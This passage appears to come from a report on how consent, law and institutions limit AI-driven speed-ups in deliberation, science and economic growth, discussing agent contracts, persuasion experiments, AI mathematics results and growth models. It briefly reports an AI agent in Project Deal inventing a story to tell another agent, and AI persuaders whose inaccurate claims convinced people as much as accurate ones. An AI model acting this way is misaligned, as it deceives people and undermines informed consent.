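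*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, says there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. An article on the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* page accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. People who never speak to each other may be less willing to compromise later.

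Approving a statement is also much easier than acting on it. A town's residents might all endorse "new homes should come with better bus services" and still disagree about which field to build on and who pays for the buses. A system designed to win approval may succeed by using wording that leaves such questions open. Tessler and colleagues did not ask participants to give up money, land or a right to object, so their results can't show whether an agreement would hold if one of those were at stake.

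A group's agreement also doesn't bind people outside it. In April 2017, after five weekends of meetings, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people voted to recommend liberalising the country's abortion law. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, voters approved a constitutional change in May 2018, and a new law took effect in January 2019, about 20 months after the assembly voted. AI mediation might have shortened the five weekends, but Parliament and the voters would still have had to take the remaining steps, which gave the decision its authority.

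Mediation could still save a lot of time when people misunderstand each other, for example if a developer learns in the first week that residents mostly object to lorries passing a school.

### When software can bind a person or company

Under an American federal law in force since 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software formed it, so long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Most states have a similar rule, which applies even if nobody reviewed the terms. The law treats the software as a tool, so the person or company using it makes the contract. Anthropic's *Project Deal* therefore goes too far when it says that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals for people "simply don't exist yet".

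These rules suit an online shop that accepts any order at the listed price, but they give less guidance when an agent misreads its instructions. If a company tells a human buyer to spend at most $10,000 and he signs a contract for $15,000, the contract usually binds the company if the company had led the seller to reasonably believe that the buyer had the authority to sign. Courts may reach similar results for AI agents, but a seller who knows that agents sometimes make things up may have less reason to rely on one. In *Project Deal*, for instance, an agent made up a story about having just moved into a new home and told it to another agent.

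A Canadian case suggests that companies can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not a contract negotiated by an AI agent.

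Who should pay when an agent causes harm is also unsettled. Shahidi and colleagues describe a choice between negligence, under which a user or developer pays if they were careless, and strict liability, under which the firm that made or deployed the system pays even if it was careful. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive extends strict liability to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so someone whose agent overpaid for a car would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

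Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect markets of AI agents to emerge without anyone designing them, and to affect the ordinary economy. These markets could cause harm that no single agent is responsible for, such as when thousands of agents together drive up a price. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether the person harmed could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. Until such questions are answered, many companies will probably still require a person to sign large contracts, so each contract will have to wait for a signature.

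### Consents that nobody else can give

The law lets people delegate most commercial decisions, but it reserves some others for the person concerned. England's Mental Capacity Act gives no one the power to vote, marry or consent to sex on behalf of an adult who can't decide for herself. An adult can appoint someone to make medical decisions for her, but the appointee can act only after she has lost the ability to decide, and must be a person aged at least 18, which rules out software.

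A patient might tell an agent to accept any trial whose risks fall below a certain level. That would normally not be valid consent to a particular trial, because she has to know what the trial involves. American research rules do let people give broad consent in advance for future studies of stored samples and personal data. Lawmakers could extend broad consent to more kinds of studies, but a mistake with an experimental drug is more likely to injure someone than a mistake with a stored sample.

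Public officials also hold powers they can't freely delegate, such as a minister's authority to decide whether to approve a power line. If Parliament changed the law to let software decide, it would have to choose whom voters could hold responsible for a bad decision.

Delegation can therefore remove much more of the wait from buying components than from recruiting patients or approving a reactor.

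### When an AI system persuades people to agree

Even when people have to answer for themselves, an AI system could try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

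The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system raised it by 21 pence.

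The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, the average number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that factual detail persuades people, and finds that studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to the individual adds much.

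An AI system that persuades this well could get a landowner's signature or a patient's agreement sooner. But valid consent requires understanding, and the experiments give some reason to worry that people would agree without it. Participants could hardly tell when an AI or human persuader was making inaccurate claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants felt they had learned as much from them.

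Much of the persuasion also wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading does not prove that the original opinions were uninformed, since people also forget good arguments. But large projects often depend on people who can change their minds, such as patients who can leave a trial or residents who can vote against a scheme they supported months earlier.

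These experiments involved paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the stakes were a changed rating or a few pence, much lower than in selling a farm. A landowner may take advice, check the claims or refuse to chat with the developer's AI at all. Opponents of the project can also use persuasive AI, so residents may hear more arguments from both sides and take longer to decide.

The same ability to supply information could also make consent more valid, since longer conversations seem to help patients understand trials. Patients can also ask an AI system questions they were embarrassed to ask a doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI might leave people better informed, though some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

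How an AI seeks consent depends heavily on what its owner rewards. A company that judges its AI by how many people sign has a reason to let it keep making claims, but if it judges the AI by how many people can explain the main risks afterwards, it has a reason to slow down and should accept that some will refuse. A hospital could test the AI's effect by randomly assigning patients who are considering a clinical trial to an AI explanation or an ordinary consent conversation, then comparing how well they understood the trial, how many joined and how many later regretted it. If more patients joined after the AI explanation but understood the trial no better, persuasion would be the more likely reason.

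A pause before consent took effect would also help, because people could check what the AI had told them and reconsider. If it matched the 14 days that EU law gives consumers to cancel most online purchases, it would add two weeks to the wait.

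## How fast science could advance, field by field

AI will probably speed up fields like mathematics, where a researcher can prove a theorem without asking anyone, much more than fields like medicine, where testing a drug requires patients. The table ranks five fields roughly by how much they depend on outsiders, and gives the step that would probably limit each field's progress if analysis were instant and free.

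| Field | Outsiders it depends on | Step that would set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Other mathematicians, who check and use the results | Understanding a proof well enough to build on it |
| AI research | Suppliers of chips and electricity | Running experiments on a limited number of computers |
| Laboratory biology | Suppliers of samples, and ethics committees for work on animals | Growing and measuring cells and animals |
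| Medicine | Patients, hospitals, ethics committees and regulators | Recruiting patients and following them up |
| Social science | Participants, governments and owners of data | Getting access to people or data, then waiting for outcomes |

The ranking is a judgement, and projects within each field vary a lot. An economist who reanalyses public data needs nobody's help, while one who wants to test a new welfare policy may need a government to change the law. Similarly, Jones expects that superintelligent AI could enormously speed up fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly.

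### The threshold for tenfold progress

Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress at least tenfold. He chose this figure because the industrial revolution raised economic growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700.

In his model with θ = −1, even infinitely capable AI makes progress ten times faster only if it takes over at least 53% of today's human research tasks. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines have to become about 100 times more productive to reach that speed, but at 80% about ten times is enough.

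In the model, the threshold rises with the strength of the bottlenecks, from about 30% of human tasks at θ = −½ to 68% at θ = −2. The model assumes that managers can use the money AI saves to speed up the remaining human steps. If money can't speed them up, the threshold at θ = −1 rises to 85%.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced most of the work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it produced one family of related results for about every 11 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

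Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one of them undermined all three. It has since corrected others. Nobody has carefully checked all 722, so the three withdrawals don't give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects that most of the results are right or repairable, but that some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

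Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. When OpenAI published ten results in August, its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts still found that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without properly citing them, Scientific American reports. OpenAI described the October manuscripts as raw research data and left more of this work to readers.

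#### Checking a proof and understanding it

Lean can make checking much faster. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and that checking the proof in Lean took another 17. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put the 166-page paper into Lean. His estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, which is a guess. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the work would have taken people more than 13,000 hours.

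After a computer checks the Lean code, people still have to confirm that it proves the intended result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean code contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but mathematicians who read the paper to understand the verified proof may be studying the wrong argument.

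OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, which is part of another famous problem. Existence here means that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces make sense without any approximation. Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

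The most striking example is very recent, and the main source for it is a single newsletter. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean long. By the next day, independent mathematicians said they had checked it with several programs. Mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft, written without AI, that its author had shared with colleagues months earlier. They will also need months to learn what they can from Alpöge's proof.

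If these accounts hold up, software has made it possible to accept a proof within days, but people still need months to understand it. Mathematics has therefore already sped up a lot if progress means proving more theorems, but if it means people understanding more, progress is still limited by how fast they can absorb proofs. Melissa Lee of Monash University takes the second view in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, arguing that mathematicians establish truth by consensus and that the definitive test of OpenAI's results will be the community's own assessment.

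The next theorem may not be delayed if people don't understand the last one, though, because an AI system can build on a verified result that nobody has read. Understanding matters more when people want to apply the result or decide which problem to tackle next. Several mathematicians suspect that the model even chose some of the questions it answered in October, because the questions were so specific. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

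Faster proofs also don't necessarily speed up the fields that use them. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the Yang-Mills problem, called the new proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. The proof builds on a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", which suggests that a shortage of skill delayed the proof. He thinks the other half of the problem, which has no comparable earlier work to build on, is still far from solved.

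#### Why mathematicians' goodwill still matters

AI can prove theorems without mathematicians' permission, but it learns from their work. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement saying that AI companies harm the field by treating its problems as benchmarks. Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas in its Navier-Stokes work, which OpenAI denied. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. If mathematicians respond by keeping unfinished ideas to themselves, both AI systems and colleagues will have less to build on.

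OpenAI says its model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that the three computer scientists examining the claim include two of those who proposed the hypothesis. The three asked for the proof to be released immediately and wrote an open letter asking colleagues how to verify such results, who should see them early and how to share the credit. Agreeing on answers will take time, and new proofs can appear in the meantime.

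### AI research

An AI company controls most of the steps in its own research. It can change the code, start an experiment and act on the result without asking a regulator or recruiting participants.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece, so the figure needs an independent check. Despite Claude's larger role, the company's September system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, found no sustained twofold acceleration.

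Both findings can be true. In Jones's model with θ = −1, automating 26% of human research tasks speeds up progress by only about 20% if the AI is no more productive than today's machines. Progress would double only if the machines also became about four times more productive. This probably overstates the effect, because work that Claude leads under supervision still takes some human time. The calculation also assumes that labour accounts for two thirds of research spending, but AI companies probably spend a larger share on computing than this implies.

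Better ideas can't immediately remove the limits set by computing power. Suppose a research cycle takes four weeks, with one to design an experiment, two to run it and one to interpret the results and choose the next experiment. If AI made all the thinking instant, the cycle would still take two weeks, so research would go only twice as fast. More chips could shorten the run if the experiment can be split between them, and better AI might find a smaller experiment that answers the same question. But chips cost money, and new data centres may need permits and grid connections. According to Epoch AI, forecasts depend crucially on how much the need for computing power to run experiments holds back AI research.

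AI research differs from other fields because its results can speed up the research itself. Whether this feedback leads to faster and faster progress depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double its AI's capability, and each further doubling needs 30% more research than the last.

- If every doubling makes research 20% faster, the next one takes 13 months, and progress gradually slows.
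- If every doubling makes research 50% faster, the next one takes 10.4 months and the one after that 9 months, so progress accelerates.

In the second case, the acceleration still ends if part of the work can't get faster. Once research nears the twofold limit in the four-week example, each doubling takes longer than the last because the problems keep getting harder. AI that also makes experiments cheaper could raise the limit and prolong the acceleration.

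*Understanding AI* suggests that proving the Riemann Hypothesis took mathematical skills similar to those companies need to improve AI models, so faster AI progress may follow. The article says that nobody knows whether this is so.

### Biology and medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could give us "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He counts those 5-10 years from when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

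Much of Amodei's argument rests on a small number of discoveries, usually new ways to measure or alter living things. He estimates that biology makes about one such discovery a year and that together they drive more than half of its progress. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Because the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, Amodei thinks they depend more on skill than on luck or money. He therefore expects that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make them at least ten times faster.

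If these discoveries drove exactly half of biology's progress and the rest continued at today's pace, making the discoveries ten times faster would speed up biology 5.5 times. A tenfold speed-up would require the rest of biology to speed up as well. Amodei thinks it mostly would, because other advances follow from the big discoveries.

He doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because some experiments take a fixed time and researchers have to learn from one before they can design the next. But he thinks most of the big discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once.

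Amodei also expects human constraints to loosen. He argues that very effective drugs need shorter trials, and he thinks AI could improve animal and cell experiments so that companies need fewer rounds of human testing.

#### Where Amodei and Jones differ

Amodei's forecast and Jones's more cautious conclusion differ mainly in the share of human research tasks they assume AI can take over. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that performs, directs or improves nearly everything biologists do. If that means taking over 80% or 90% of their tasks, Jones's model also allows tenfold progress, but it does not if AI can take over fewer than half.

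The estimated speed-up from AI depends heavily on how tasks are counted. If an AI system chooses which cells to grow, a technician still has to do the physical work. Robots could take over much of that work too, but they could not decide for a patient whether to join a trial.

It would also be hard to speed up progress tenfold by shortening each project. In the 36-month model project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe, three months go to biological processes that nobody can shorten. To finish ten times faster, the team would have to do everything else in about 18 days. Amodei's forecast is more plausible if AI runs many projects at once, but ten times as many projects would need far more laboratory equipment, robots or staff.

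In medicine, trial length matters because researchers often have to learn from one attempt before starting the next. Amodei allows about a year for a drug and expects "a few tries" to be enough, so three tries would fit easily into his five to ten years. But a trial like rentosertib's might take 34 months from recruitment to approval. At that pace, three tries would take eight and a half years, not counting the smaller trials that come first.

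Trials also make it hard to see what AI has already contributed. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* criticises people who credit AI with discovering a cancer vaccine whose Phase I trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It anticipates the reply that future superintelligences with robot laboratories would need fewer measurements and could simulate the rest. That could well happen for many early experiments, but regulators would also have to trust simulations before they could replace human trials.

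### Social science

Between 1994 and 1998, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment used a lottery to offer housing vouchers to poor families in five cities. Only about half of the families offered a voucher for moving to a low-poverty area used it. In 2016, the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz showed that children who moved before age 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties. AI could have analysed the data in minutes, but the researchers would still have had to wait for the children to grow up and for access to their tax records.

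Language models might replace some studies of people. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 is perfect. Researchers could use such predictions to choose which experiments to run. But the experiments measured immediate answers to surveys, which are easier to predict than what a family will do with a voucher or how its children will fare 20 years later.

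Social scientists can also use faster analysis to learn more from data that governments already hold. Once a tax office has approved access, AI could test hundreds of questions with the same records. The office would still have to check that the published results don't reveal anyone's identity, so its privacy staff could become the new bottleneck.

### Why trends in software tasks don't settle the question

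Forecasters often rely on measurements by METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same work. It estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. In METR's original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the best systems at the time could do tasks of about an hour. By May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

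Epoch AI gives several reasons this trend may not carry over to other work. The result depends heavily on the type of task. If researchers had used chess, the computers of the early 1990s would already have seemed capable of tasks lasting hours or days. Many jobs also need more than a 50% success rate. When the horizon was one hour at 50%, it was about 15 minutes at 80% and, by a rough extrapolation, less than a minute at 99%. If the same ratio held, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would be about ten minutes at 99%.

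Real tasks also depend on information that an AI system may not have. In Epoch AI's example of an email about a possible job, AI can write a good reply in seconds, but it may not know whether the recipient wants the job or when she is free to talk. Companies could give AI access to more calendars, messages and records of conversations, but this would raise privacy questions and require people's consent.

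Mistakes are often harder to undo when other people are involved. If an AI agent writes a program that fails, it can usually try again with little harm done. If it insults a landowner or gives a patient the wrong information, that person may refuse to deal with the developer or hospital again. A 50% success rate may therefore be useful for writing code but unacceptable when asking people for consent.

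A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person, not how much sooner a project finishes. Suppose a researcher needs four hours to write an application to an ethics committee that takes 50 days to reply. An AI system with a 16-hour horizon may be able to write the application, but doubling that horizon to 32 hours would not make the committee reply any sooner.

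A more direct test would track how long similar projects take from year to year. For clinical trials, researchers could record the time from the finished protocol to the first patient, and how much of it was spent drafting, waiting for replies and correcting mistakes. If waiting times fell as organisations adopted better AI, that would be evidence that the trend in software was starting to extend to work that involves other people.

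## What the limits imply for forecasts of economic growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Forecasts of how AI will affect that rate range from almost no change to growth of more than 30% a year by 2040. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how long the slow human tasks will hold back everything else.

### Baumol's cost disease

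In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why live performances kept getting more expensive. Four musicians take about as long to play a Beethoven quartet today as they would have in Beethoven's lifetime, so their output per hour has barely changed. But wages elsewhere rise as factories become more productive, and employers have to raise musicians' pay too or lose them to other jobs. Costs therefore rise fastest where productivity grows most slowly, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

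Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half make goods and half look after elderly people, and everyone wants goods and care in equal amounts. Productivity in goods rises by 10% a year, while productivity in care never changes. Making the same goods takes fewer people each year, so workers move into care. After 24 years, each goods worker makes ten times as much, but nine people make goods and 91 provide care. The economy has about 1.8 times as much of both. It can never have more than twice as much, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

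Growth in any year is roughly 10% multiplied by the share of workers who make goods. Growth starts at about 5% and falls to 0.9% after 24 years, even though factories keep improving at the same rate. Over the same period, the cost of an hour of care rises from one unit of goods to ten.

Growth slows because people in this economy won't accept more goods in place of care. If they would, workers could stay in the fast-improving industry and growth would speed up. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this willingness. It is zero in the example, and the cost disease weakens as σ rises towards 1.

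### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), applies this reasoning to individual tasks. (Charles Jones is not Benjamin Jones, who built the model of research.) In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so switching saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

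Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of people at theirs. They also estimate that if American firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, while the existing kinds of machine improved as they did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving the same machines further would have achieved little, because the tasks left to people would have held back output.

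They set σ at 0.3, which implies stronger bottlenecks than the 0.5 Benjamin Jones uses for research. Part of their evidence is that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on them.

Jones and Tonetti also give a formula for what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs. Output rises by a factor of

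(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, AI that became infinitely productive at all of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

The second result is low partly because the formula assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the number of people doing those tasks would double and the gain would be nearly 50%. Some would need years of training first.

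### Their forecasts

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model in two ways.

If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations cannot describe a real economy from then on. This faster scenario is also extreme because its growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

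The numbers are preliminary and have changed between drafts. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones put growth in 2040 at 13% instead of 10% in the fast case, and at 2.6% instead of 2.5% in the slow one. According to Marginal Revolution, the February draft reported that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people across the sectors studied, while the March draft reports at least 3.

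The weakest measurement is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

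The long-run forecast is even more sensitive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, growth in their slow case eventually approaches 19% a year, though long after 2075. At a pace of about 1.8%, their approximate formula would give explosive growth. No one can measure automation since 1950 that precisely, so the model is much more informative about the next few decades than about long-run growth.

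Long-run growth also depends on whether people keep some tasks permanently. If machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, the formula gives a gain of about 3.6 times. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which is half a percent a year in the model. In the slow version, the first 75 years or so look the same whether machines eventually do everything or never do the last 5%.

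### Human labour is a wider category than consent

Jones and Tonetti count every task that people still do as a weak link. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Only the deal is mainly about reaching agreement. Their results do not depend on whether the remaining human tasks involve reaching agreement.

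The claim that consent and institutional coordination will be the last weak links is therefore separate from the model and untested by it. The main argument for it is that better AI can replace an electrician's skill but not a regulator's authority or a patient's answer.

Consent may restrict less of the economy than labour does. A car factory needs workers for every car, but one building permit covers decades of production. The need for consent mostly limits new sites, new products and large changes, so a factory that already has its permits can keep improving its machines. The need for human physical work could easily remain the tighter limit on growth until robots improve.

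Where the need for consent does slow work, though, the model may underestimate the delay. It assumes that doubling the number of workers on a task doubles its output, which isn't true of a decision that only one landowner can make.

### From faster research to a faster economy

Benjamin Jones points out that after the bottlenecks within research come bottlenecks across industries. AI may take over enough research tasks to transform one industry, but the whole economy speeds up only if other industries also improve or people spend much more on what the transformed industry produces.

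Suppose industries that make up 30% of spending improve by 10% a year and all the others by 1%. The economy then grows by 3.7% a year. If the fast industries become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 10%, growth falls to 1.9%, even though no industry has slowed down.

New ideas also have to spread between companies. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, discusses a study of this. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth stayed weak. One explanation, from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, is that ideas are getting harder to find. For example, they estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

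Teresa Fort and her co-authors dispute that ideas have become harder to find. Using more than four decades of data on American firms, they find that each research dollar yields at least as many ideas as before, and that ideas still help firms grow. They attribute the slowdown in growth to something that affects all firms equally. If they are right, millions of AI scientists would not necessarily restore faster growth.

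The study does not identify the cause. The Economic Innovation Group suggests three possible causes, which are slower spread of ideas from leading firms, an ageing population, and regulation that protects established companies. AI could affect each differently. It might offset a shortage of workers quite directly, but it cannot repeal regulations.

### Slow sectors and slow adoption

Tyler Cowen argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that institutions will slow AI's effect on economic growth, though he expects AI itself to improve quickly. Much of the American economy is already in inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and he doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. Because of Baumol's cost disease, these sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy as others become more productive.

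Cowen also argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he writes, drug approval will limit progress until the FDA improves. The clinical trial timetable suggests that patient recruitment and the course of the disease would limit progress at least as much. Cowen also cites Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the quality of the whole, and argues that people will be the worst performers in teams that combine them with very capable AI.

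He guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. An increase from 2% to 2.5% would make people about 28% richer after 50 years than they would otherwise have been. Other economists' estimates for the next decade include both lower and higher figures. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate, in a reply, of 0.7 points.

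Cowen supports his guess mainly with history. Electricity took perhaps 40 years to spread, and American growth has stayed close to 2% through huge changes in technology. He admits he can't explain this steadiness. Charles Jones suggests in his talk that great inventions such as electricity and computers may have kept growth from falling. If so, AI might only maintain 2% growth for a while longer. The steady trend therefore makes a sudden jump look unlikely, but it is no evidence of what would happen if machines could do nearly everything, because no past machine has had that ability.

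Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from an AI breakthrough to its economic effects into four stages: inventing a method, turning it into a product, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. In Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, his examples of the first three are language models, the code editors that companies built on them, and individuals creating simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first stage does little to shorten the others. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together.

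In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give several pieces of evidence:

- American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising.
- Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.
- In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.
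- In law and scientific research, competitors may use AI to produce more work against each other, which leaves society little better off.

Air traffic control is the best example of institutional delay, since the technology exists and the benefits are clear. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence because a change to the product removed the obstacle almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses the model automatically. The figures for doctors describe the tools of 2023 and 2024.

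They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system raised more than professional canvassers. This casts some doubt on the prediction, although the amounts were small.

A critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. They still expect limits outside the technology to hold, because redesigning an AI system doesn't reform the institutions around it.

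### Objections to the growth models

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. It treats innovation as one general stock of ideas that improves every task, but companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, because those would be the most profitable to automate. The model also has no way for AI research to speed itself up separately from other research.

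Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment instead of with the human population. He questions the assumption that a task uses either machines or people. If AI makes a person faster at a bottleneck task without replacing her, the bottleneck eases. The assistant that helps English planning officers draft their reports is an example.

These changes would probably raise the growth forecast, but their effect would vary by the type of human step. Targeted research and digital workers help with tasks that need skill, and making officials faster helps where files wait for a busy person. None of these changes shortens a 21-day comment period. Coey has not built a model that includes his changes, so he can't say how much they would raise the forecast.

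In some economists' models, growth explodes despite bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn tasks from data, and data from one task can help to automate another. Growth explodes in finite time even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other, because the data never wears out and keeps extending what machines can do. Whether this applies to consent depends on what machines can learn from the data. A system trained on records of past planning decisions could learn to decide like an official, but the training would not give it an official's powers.

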